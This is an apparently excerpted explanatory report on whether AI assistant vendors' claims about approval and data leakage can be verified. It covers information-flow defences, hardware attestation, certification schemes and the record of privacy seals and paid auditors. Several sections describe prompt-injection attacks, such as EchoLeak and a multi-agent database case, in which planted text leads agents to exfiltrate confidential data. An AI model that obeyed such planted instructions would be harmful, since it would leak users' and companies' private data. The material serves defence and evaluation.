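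In January 2026 a district judge upheld orders requiring OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs with identifying details removed, the National Law Review reported. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). On 2 November the copyright case was still waiting for a ruling (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

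A promise to delete data after 30 days is therefore weaker than a promise not to store it. The order prevented OpenAI from deleting data on schedule for several months, but it did not affect customers whose text OpenAI had never stored. A careful seller would add "unless the law requires us to keep it" to any deletion period, as OpenAI's terms do.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can use an assistant to steal data only if the assistant can access private data, read text that outsiders can write, and send information out. Security researchers often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The example assistant reads the employee's files, reads strangers' emails and opens web links, so it has all three.

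Microsoft told customers that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into its office software, showed employees only company data that they already had permission to see. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw, known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider get such data by sending an email. Copilot could follow instructions in the email, collect other information from the company's files and mail, and include it in a request that the sender could observe. The employee did not have to click anything. According to the case study *EchoLeak* (2025), it was the first attack of this kind on an AI product in real use.

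Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no customer who had been attacked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's claim about permissions was true even while the flaw existed, because Copilot was using the employee's own permissions. The claim was about what employees could see, but an office manager could easily have taken it to mean that outsiders could not steal data.

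A lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody used such a flaw. In a related case, a crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send data from a connected Gmail account to an attacker. The request went out from OpenAI's servers, so it might have left no trace in the victim's browser or the company's own monitoring. Researchers reported that flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

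A seller can break the combination by removing any one part, such as the link-opening tool. But many useful tasks need all three parts. One example is reading a supplier's offer, comparing it with a confidential budget and replying.

### Software that tracks where data came from

Information-flow control keeps all three parts but restricts how they interact. Ordinary software records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks those records before the agent does anything with consequences. The idea dates from the 1970s, and researchers began applying it to AI agents in earnest in 2025.

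CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, uses two models. If an employee asks, "Summarise this contract and send the summary to Dana," a planning model reads only this request and writes a short program that fetches the contract, has it summarised and sends the result. Ordinary software runs the program and calls a second model, which has no tools, to read the contract and write the summary. If the contract contains a hidden instruction to email a competitor, the planning model never reads it, so the instruction cannot add a step to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

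The hidden text can still affect the data the program handles. If the program takes Dana's address from an email, an attacker could supply a false one. CaMeL therefore tags each value with its source and its permitted readers, and checks a rule before each tool call. It can block a confidential summary from being sent to an address that came from a stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that allows email, where an attacker could still send data out in a plausible-looking message.

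*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels data as trusted or untrusted and lists who may read it. When an agent combines documents, only people allowed to read all of them may read the result, and FIDES allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the contract, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the budget, only Ben and Chloe may receive a summary of both.

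A second rule blocks consequential actions if untrusted text influenced the decision to take them. To avoid blocking nearly everything, FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model behind a placeholder. The planner can pass the placeholder to another tool, or send a yes-or-no question about the text to a separate model that has no tools. The one-bit answer is far too small to carry a hidden instruction.

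These rules stop data from flowing directly to the wrong person, but they do not cover what an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. For example, the assistant might open one web page if the contract is worth more than a million dollars and another if it is worth less. Neither address contains any of the contract's text, but the websites' operators could learn something about its value. Costa and colleagues do not try to prevent such indirect leaks, or leaks through timing, because doing so would block too many ordinary tasks. The rules also cannot ensure that a summary is accurate, since hidden text can still mislead the model that writes it.

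### How many tasks still get done

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, when there was no attack.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
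| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, but with checks none succeeded against either agent, once the researchers had excluded cases that the benchmark had scored wrongly. The checks therefore provided the security but made the agent less useful, and the more elaborate design of FIDES recovered some of the lost usefulness. FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, though a better model narrowed the gap. With OpenAI's o1, it completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

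CaMeL's designers reported a smaller loss. Their system completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models and rules.

Costa and colleagues had the benchmark's list of attacks, so they could mark every field the attacks used as untrusted, and the perfect score against attacks depended partly on this. A seller has no such list. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), which announced an experimental release of FIDES for developers in May, warns that the software treats any tool without a label as trusted and public. If the example assistant's engineers forgot to label a new calendar tool, an attacker could plant instructions in a meeting invitation and the checks would let them through. Developers can also have FIDES ask a person to approve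 a blocked action, but the protection then depends on how carefully that person reads the request.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends these designs by checking the planning model's whole program before any of it runs. Its software converts the program into a map of every path it could take, and a model checker searches all the paths for any that break a rule such as "never send a private message to an untrusted recipient". The software then shows the planner any offending path so that it can repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe program, but the simplification does not hide violations. *Flowsh* (2026) applies information-flow control to the command line, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies it to privacy leaks.

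A proof about one agent does not automatically apply to a product made of several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. Text planted in the applicant database passed through the coordinating agent into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with a new protocol that keeps instructions and untrusted data in separate channels between agents. The researchers tested only CaMeL's protection of the plan, without its rules about data.

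### Hosting that a customer can check

Information-flow control does not stop the provider from reading the data. Remote attestation, the hardware's signed proof of which software a server is running, can help with that. It usually works like this:

1. The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
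3. The sealed software creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one to itself.
4. The hardware signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public encryption key.
5. The customer's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a published list of approved software.
6. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request with the public key, so only the sealed software can read it.

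A successful check proves which software is running, but not that the software is harmless. A program that copied every request to a disk would also pass if its fingerprint were on the list, so outsiders must be able to examine the software behind each entry.

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its design lets the phone send data only to servers whose software appears in a public log, which Apple can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect, along with a tool for running it on a Mac, and pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. The servers are meant to delete each request after answering it, and they give administrators no general way to log in.

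Meta followed in April 2025 with Private Processing, the system behind WhatsApp's private AI features and, later, Incognito Chat. The phone compares the server's fingerprint with a log kept by another company, so Meta cannot change the log alone. Unlike Apple, which designs its own server chips, Meta uses processors from AMD and Nvidia.

Researchers can look for flaws in the published software and check whether it stores requests. The phone app is harder to examine. Apple or Meta writes that too, and it has to verify the server's software correctly. Researchers also have to trust the chip maker to protect its signing keys and the hardware to report the right fingerprint for the software.

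In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack, TEE.fail, that weakened this last assumption. They used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory, and from that traffic they recovered secret keys from machines with Intel and AMD processors. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations, so an attacker could forge a proof that a customer's device would accept. Weeks earlier, other researchers had shown that a device costing about $50 could defeat similar protections on servers with older memory. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models.

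These attacks require physical access to the server and control of its software, so a remote attacker cannot use them. But Meta keeps the servers in its own buildings, so its claim that "not even Meta" can read a conversation depends partly on locks, cameras and staff rules, which are matters of policy. The researchers did not demonstrate their attack on Apple's chips, so it is not direct evidence against Private Cloud Compute, though Apple must also control who has physical access to its servers.

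### Testing "Your data cannot leave your company"

The example assistant fails to prevent two of the three kinds of leak, those to providers and to attackers. The third kind, in which a model could later repeat a contract, depends on the training terms, which the seller does not mention. The seller's claim would be false even with better hosting, because an assistant that sends mail is partly meant to move data out of the company.

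An accurate claim for the current product would be: "We send the text your assistant works on to our model host, which does not train on it and deletes it within 30 days unless the law or a safety investigation requires keeping it longer. The assistant also opens web links without asking, and a malicious email could use them to steal your data." To support the first sentence, the seller would need its contract with the host, proof that it had turned off response storage and uploaded no files, and a record showing that it had never opted in to training. It would also have to state how long it keeps text on its own servers.

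Few sellers would publish the second part, so they have a good reason to remove the link-opening tool. The seller could then write, "Until you click Send, the assistant shares your text only with us and our model host." The inventory of tools and credentials would support most of this claim. EchoLeak showed that the inventory also has to include anything else that contacts an outside computer, such as an image that the app loads while displaying an answer.

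The seller could claim that neither it nor the host can read the text only if both ran sealed software and the employee's device checked the proof before each exchange. To be honest, the seller would also have to add "unless someone tampers with the servers". Sealed hosting would not prevent leaks through links, because an assistant on a sealed server could still open a web address that contains the text of a contract.

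The seller can come closest to its original claim by installing the model and the rest of the assistant on the office's own computers, behind a network rule that blocks every outgoing connection except to the mail server. It could then say, "The assistant runs on your computers, and text can leave them only in an email that you send." The office's own engineers could check this by reading the network rule and watching the traffic. The office would still need to guard against employees sending the wrong email.

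## What do today's AI certificates attest?

If the assistant ran on the office's computers, the office's own engineers could check the claim about leaks. Most offices buy a product that runs elsewhere, so they depend on someone who has inspected it, and a certificate is the usual sign of such an inspection. But many of the certificates that AI companies advertise cover the company and its procedures, not what the product can do.

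### The standard, the certifier and the accreditor

A certificate usually depends on three organisations. A standards body writes the requirements, a certification body checks whether a company meets them, and an accreditor checks that the certification body is competent.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, published the standard ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. ISO explains that it sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews it uses to control its AI work. Certification bodies such as BSI, the British standards institution, audit companies against the standard. UKAS, the UK's national accreditor, checks BSI against the general rules for certifiers. Since ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, UKAS can also apply extra rules for certifiers that audit AI management. On 17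 November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first body UKAS had accredited for this work. The Dutch accreditor had also approved it.

UKAS judges whether BSI audits competently, not the products of BSI's customers. Accreditation therefore gives a buyer more reason to trust the audit but does not widen what the audit covered.

A certificate may cover a company's management of AI, its security programme or a particular product. The seller of the example assistant could hold one of each. None of the schemes below certifies that a general-purpose language model is safe, so the seller could not get such a certificate from its model host.

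### Management and security: ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor reads policies, interviews staff and samples records. The company chooses from a list of 38 controls and must justify any it leaves out. It pays the certifier, and the certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit at least once a year. Buyers can usually see the certificate and a sentence describing its scope, but not the audit report.

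The seller of the example assistant could pass the audit with the link-opening tool still in place if it recorded the risk that the tool could leak a contract, had a manager accept that risk and scheduled a review for next year. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, by the adviser AIQI, says the standard focuses on organisational practices, while the EU AI Act focuses on individual systems and product safety. BSI sells a separate assessment of a product's technical design.

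SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a service provider's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the company designed its controls as of one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Every report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional. The company chooses and pays the accountant, and usually shows the report only to customers who ask and agree to keep it confidential.

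A Type 2 report could show that the assistant's seller restricted staff access to stored files and deleted them on schedule. That is good evidence for a policy claim such as "We delete your text within 30 days". But the security specialist Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents. An accountant could find every control working and have no reason to check how the assistant responds to a stranger's email containing an instruction to open a link.

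### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 addresses those risks directly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, which cover prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An outside auditor reviews the product every year, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, an auditor must examine production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, before AIUC issues a certificate. The standard includes safeguards against data leakage and tests for unauthorised tool calls, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop it.

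For the example assistant, the code review would be more useful than the prompts because it would reveal the link-opening tool, and the prompts might not.

AIUC-1 has no outside accreditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Sellers choose their own auditors, who compete for repeat business. Zeltser compares this to credit rating, where companies pay for their own ratings. AIUC's founders answer that they would bear the losses from a bad agent they had certified. That gives them a reason to be strict about harms that lead to claims, but a leak that nobody notices would cost an insurer nothing.

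### Singapore's tests and accredited testers

Singapore's AI Verify uses technical tests and checks of a company's processes to assess an AI system against 11 principles. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), a company can run it without outside help. The result is a report on one named model and use, not a certificate. The original toolkit tested fairness, explainability and robustness in models that predict or classify, so a good result would be little evidence of whether an AI agent asks permission before sending email.

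Other Singaporean programmes cover products more like the assistant. Since July 2025, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the country has matched companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms. By May 2026 these firms had tested 30 applications, including a hospital's clinical guidance chatbot and an accounting app with autonomous agents (AI Verify Foundation, *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, 2026). They consider risks including data disclosure and too little human oversight.

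On 14 October 2026 Singapore announced a guide to testing agents and a scheme for accrediting testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Under the guide, testers check which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). These are the right checks for the example assistant, because the first would reveal its link-opening tool.

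The AI Tester Accreditation Programme accredits testing firms, not products. An accredited firm has shown that it can carry out particular kinds of test, and it must renew its accreditation every 12 months. The foundation's description of the programme states that accreditation is "not a guarantee" that a tested system is completely safe. A seller that advertises "tested by an accredited firm" has therefore not disclosed what the firm tested or found.

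### Common Criteria and the EU's version of it

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Governments have used it since the 1990s for products such as operating systems and smartcards. The seller writes a document called a security target, which names the product and version, the threats the product should resist, the conditions the seller assumes and the security functions the seller claims. The seller pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product against that document. A national certification body reviews the work and issues the certificate.

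The standard has seven assurance levels, from basic functional testing to a formally verified design. Its catalogue of security functions includes access control and information-flow control, so the assistant's seller could make a claim in the security target about how the product is built, such as "The permission layer refuses any request to send mail without a click." A laboratory could then examine that layer as ordinary software, without assessing the language model. Certification bodies normally publish the security target, so a buyer can read what the laboratory checked.

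The EU has had its own scheme based on Common Criteria since February 2025. Sellers cannot certify themselves under it, and certificates normally last no more than five years. Under the AI Act, a product certified under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as the certificate covers them (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

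The drawback is that an evaluation can take many months, while the seller of an AI assistant may release a new version every week. The seller could reduce this problem by certifying only a small permission layer that seldom changes.

### Conformity assessment under EU law

The schemes described so far are voluntary for most sellers, but the AI Act makes assessment compulsory for "high-risk" systems. Before selling one, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against requirements such as data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. In some cases a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated, must take part.

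Most of these duties were to start in August 2026, but the technical standards that makers needed were late. In July the EU postponed the duties (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026). The table gives the current dates.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition | The maker, if it has fully applied the official standards or the Commission's substitute for them; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
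| Systems for critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections | The maker | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the safety law requires; the maker only if that law allows it and the maker has applied standards that also cover the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
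| Ordinary office software | Nobody | No date |

In seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list, the maker assesses its own product. The Commission can later require assessment by a notified body in those seven as well. If the official standards and the Commission's substitute for them are still missing in December 2027, makers of new biometric systems will have to use a notified body.

The example assistant is not high-risk while it handles office mail. If its seller marketed it for ranking job applicants, it would become high-risk under the employment category, and the seller would assess it itself and add the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. Buyers may mistake the mark for outside approval. A notified body's identification number appears beside the mark if one took part; otherwise, the maker did the checking.

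A pass would not establish that the assistant waits for approval. The Act requires a high-risk system to be designed so that people can supervise it and intervene, but it does not require their approval before each action. The system must also resist attacks to an appropriate degree, but the Act does not require that leaks be impossible.

When a notified body does issue a certificate, it lasts at most four years for systems on the main list and five for those in regulated products. The maker pays for the assessment, and under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) it pays the notified body directly even where the Commission's AI Office is responsible. The same regulation classifies notified bodies by the technology they are qualified to assess, and puts agents in a category for emerging technologies, separate from other generative AI. A body qualified to assess chatbots may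 therefore not be qualified to assess the assistant.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to a network, whether or not they use AI. As adopted in 2024, it requires makers to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. Most makers may assess their own products. Password managers need an outside assessor unless the maker applies official standards, and firewalls always need one. The assistant's maker could probably assess it without an outside assessor if it were an app that employees install, but the Act generally would not cover a service that runs only in a web browser. High-risk AI systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements also count as meeting those of the AI Act.

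### Standards for agents

The United States has no equivalent certificate for agents, but the government has begun work on standards. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, launched the programme described in NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned sessions with particular industries.

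The programme, as launched, is meant to produce voluntary guidelines, shared protocols and research, so it does not yet have a test that a product could pass. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that the resulting standards could later influence what large customers and supervisors demand.

The work on authorisation could matter most for claims about whether an agent can act alone. Gmail has no permission that allows only drafting, but if agents carried credentials with that limit, the mail service could refuse to send their emails. The office would then no longer have to rely on the seller's assurance that a person must click to send.

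Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking generative AI and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*). The standard would make test results from different firms easier to reproduce and compare.

### What a pass would support

Both of the example assistant's advertised sentences are false, so no sound certificate could support them. The table shows whether each scheme could support the same sentences if they were true of the product.

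| Scheme | "It cannot act without your approval" | "Your data cannot leave your company" |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No; it covers how the company manages AI | No, for the same reason |
| SOC 2 | No, though it can show that the company reviews each release | No, though it can support promises about staff access and deletion |
| AIUC-1 | In part; it includes code review and tests for unauthorised tool calls, on the agent that the seller selected | In part; it includes tests for leaks, which cannot rule out untested ones |
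| AI Verify report | No | No |
| Test by a firm accredited in Singapore | Only as far as the agreed tests go, for the version tested | The same |
| Common Criteria and the EU scheme | Yes, if the security target contains the claim, and only in the certified configuration | Yes, for the routes out that the security target covers |
| EU AI Act assessment | No; it requires human oversight, not approval of each action | No; it requires appropriate protection |
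| Cyber Resilience Act assessment | No | No; it requires protection in proportion to the risk |

A seller could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and an AI Verify report, and its customers would still not know whether links open without a click. Company certificates do help with one sub-claim in the safety case for sending mail, that customers are using the version the engineers examined. That depends on how carefully the seller manages its releases, which auditors can assess.

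### The boundary problem

A certificate covers the configuration described in it, and the customer may be using a different one. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000. The evaluation assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and covered only casual or accidental attempts to get past the security, so it offered little reassurance against determined attackers on the internet. The certificate also named a particular service pack and one additional fix, so strictly speaking an owner who installed the next security patch no longer had the certified product.

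AI agents make the problem worse because more of the product lies outside the seller's control. The assistant depends on a model host, and a SOC 2 report can exclude suppliers under the carve-out method. The seller's report could then be favourable without covering the computers that process the office's contracts, so a buyer would need the host's report too.

The boundary can also exclude part of the product. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides what counts as one and which of its agents to certify. Suppose the assistant's seller described its agent as "mail drafting and sending" and treated link opening as a separate browsing service. The auditor could correctly confirm that the agent sends nothing without a click, but the audit would not cover link opening, which is the route for stealing contracts.

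Certification schemes treat product updates differently. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, except for changes to a system that keeps learning if its maker planned and documented them at the start. AIUC retests every quarter, but a seller that updates its product weekly would release about 13 versions between tests. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation says that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes, differences in how a customer sets up the system, or risks from connecting it to other companies' software. These exclusions include much of what could go wrong with an assistant connected to an office's email.

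An audit can have a limited scope in good faith, since nobody can evaluate a product in every possible setting, but limits that buyers cannot see are a problem. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### When a true certificate misleads

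In June 2026 Cedars Digital (2026), a Singaporean company that sells carbon-accounting software, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. Its chief operating officer called the certificate a promise that the company's use of AI "is governed properly, without compromise". A representative of the certifier, SGS, said only that the company had established a governance framework aligned with international standards. The executive claimed more than the certifier did, though Cedars Digital did not claim that its product cannot do some particular harm.

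Certifiers' marketing can encourage buyers to read too much into a certificate. DNV's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* presents the certificate as a demonstration of "commitment to safe, responsible and ethical" AI, which is a claim about policy. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* goes further and offers to help customers demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for use in large companies. A buyer could easily read that as a judgement that the product is safe, but the certificate records how one configuration did in an audit and a set of tests.

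Suppose the example assistant's web page carried the line "Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" directly above "It cannot act without your approval". The certification might be real, but many readers would conclude that an outsider had checked the approval claim. The FTC judges the overall impression, so a genuine certificate would not protect the seller. It could worsen the seller's position, because the page would then imply independent support that the approval claim lacks.

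The general rules for certifiers already address part of this by requiring certification bodies to forbid customers from putting a management-system mark on a product or its packaging, or using it in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. A badge on a software product's web page can create the same impression as a mark on a box. The seller could avoid that by stating what the certificate covers: "Our company's procedures for managing AI are certified to ISO/IEC 42001. The audit did not test what the assistant can do."

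## How well have seals, labels and paid auditors worked elsewhere?

AI certificates are too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence comes from websites, phone apps, factories, medical devices and electrical goods. In these industries, the inspection behind a mark was sometimes superficial or never took place, which is a worse problem than buyers misreading a genuine certificate.

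### The TRUSTe privacy seal

From 1997 the company TRUSTe let websites that met its privacy rules display its seal. Microsoft and eBay used it, and sites paid up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seal identified safer sites. The seal could do so only if trustworthy sites were more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones.

Edelman's measure of trustworthiness came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the junk mail that arrived, and it installed downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The study covered about half a million popular sites and included a second, stricter seal from BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau.

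| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 38 per 10,000 untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 17 per 10,000 trustworthy ones. A visitor who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

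Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dubious sites gain a lot from looking trustworthy, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out because it relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared it, but New York's attorney general later sued the company for selling the details of 7.2 million users in breach of its own privacy policy.

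TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings in an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both statements may be true, and Edelman's figures cannot show how the certified sites would have behaved without TRUSTe. But on this measure, sites with the seal were no safer than sites without it, which is what a visitor wants to know.

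A better objection is that SiteAdvisor looked for spam and spyware, whereas TRUSTe's rules were about privacy. A site could send hundreds of emails a week to everyone who registered and still qualify for the seal. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a sign of general good conduct. Buyers may misread an ISO/IEC 42001 badge in a similar way.

BBBOnLine examined its applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members were less likely than other sites to be untrustworthy, but the difference was not statistically significant because only three members were untrustworthy. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications, and it eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

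In November 2014 the FTC brought a case against TRUSTe over its promise of yearly checks. The complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, alleges that the company said it recertified every member annually but did no annual review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleges that TRUSTe gave members a sentence for their privacy policies describing TRUSTe as a non-profit organisation, and kept recertifying some that still used the sentence after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The FTC charged TRUSTe with supplying the means to deceive.

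TRUSTe paid $200,000 and accepted a ban on misrepresenting its certification process, without admitting wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews involved clients on multi-year contracts and that TRUSTe had reviewed "the vast majority" of them every other year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC treated TRUSTe's description of its own checks as a factual claim, which it could compare with TRUSTe's records. It did not allege that the unreviewed sites had broken TRUSTe's rules.

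### Labels that sellers fill in themselves

Since December 2020 Apple has asked app developers to complete a privacy label that lists the data an app collects and why. Google's Play store has a similar "data safety" section. Developers write both, and Apple says it has not verified the information. The example assistant's two safety sentences are similar, because only the seller has checked them.

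Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps and compared the data they sent over the internet with their privacy labels. They found that 3,423 apps, or 67 per cent, did not comply with Apple's rules. In most of these, the label left out data that the app was sending. The researchers chose apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so the rate for the whole store is probably lower.

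Many false labels seem to be honest mistakes. Developers build apps partly from other companies' code, for example to show advertisements or count users, and they have to declare whatever data that code collects. Xiao and colleagues read 18 code suppliers' instructions for filling in the label and found 14 sets incomplete, wrong or vague. One supplier, Flurry, collected precise locations from 76 apps but did not tell developers to declare location. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a study of apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset, found that labels that denied collecting data were significantly more often wrong about outside code than about the developer's own. The assistant's seller could make the same mistake by copying its model host's statement about data.

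Google's data safety labels are no more reliable. *Do Android App Developers Accurately Report Collection of Privacy-Related Data?* (2024) checked 70 Android apps by hand and found that 37 per cent of their data safety sections denied sharing data with third parties although the apps' own privacy policies indicated that they did. About 11 per cent of the forms over-reported by declaring nearly everything, which protects the developer but leaves the user uninformed. Silva, Denipitiyage and Mahanti (2026), in *PrivPRISM*, examined the code of mobile games and found that the data safety declarations covered only 36.4 per cent of the potential accesses to sensitive data. Some of these accesses may never happen, because code that could read a location may never do so.

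*Disclosure Divergence* (2026) cites research showing that labels also answer only a minority of people's real privacy questions and leave out, for example, who receives shared data. But unlike vague marketing, labels make definite claims that outsiders can test, and researchers with the right software refuted thousands of them.

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary security label for wireless household devices that is supposed to include outside checking. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set it up in March 2024. Outside organisations would administer the label, led by the testing company UL Solutions. In June 2025 the FCC paused the programme over UL's joint venture with a Chinese firm and UL's testing sites in China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL withdrew in December.

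Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House security official, objected that the FCC could simply have required UL to test outside China. On 13 April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose a new lead administrator, the ioXt Alliance, and said it looked forward to finalising the programme with the alliance. The label therefore provides no evidence yet about whether outside checks make devices safer.

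### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors who depend on the companies they audit comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and sends a report to the state regulator. Under the scheme's formal safeguards, audit teams needed recertification from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing a false report could lose its licence.

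Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly placed about half in the new system for two years. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
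- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the cost of taking the measurements. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees, which for most of them was less than a proper audit cost.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
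- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the backchecks earned more.

At the end of the second year, the researchers also had the engineers repeat readings at plants in the old system, so they could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. The table shows the share of readings for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke) that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

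| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Independent readings | 19% | 14% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, but 59 per cent of the independent readings were above it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the honesty of the firms.

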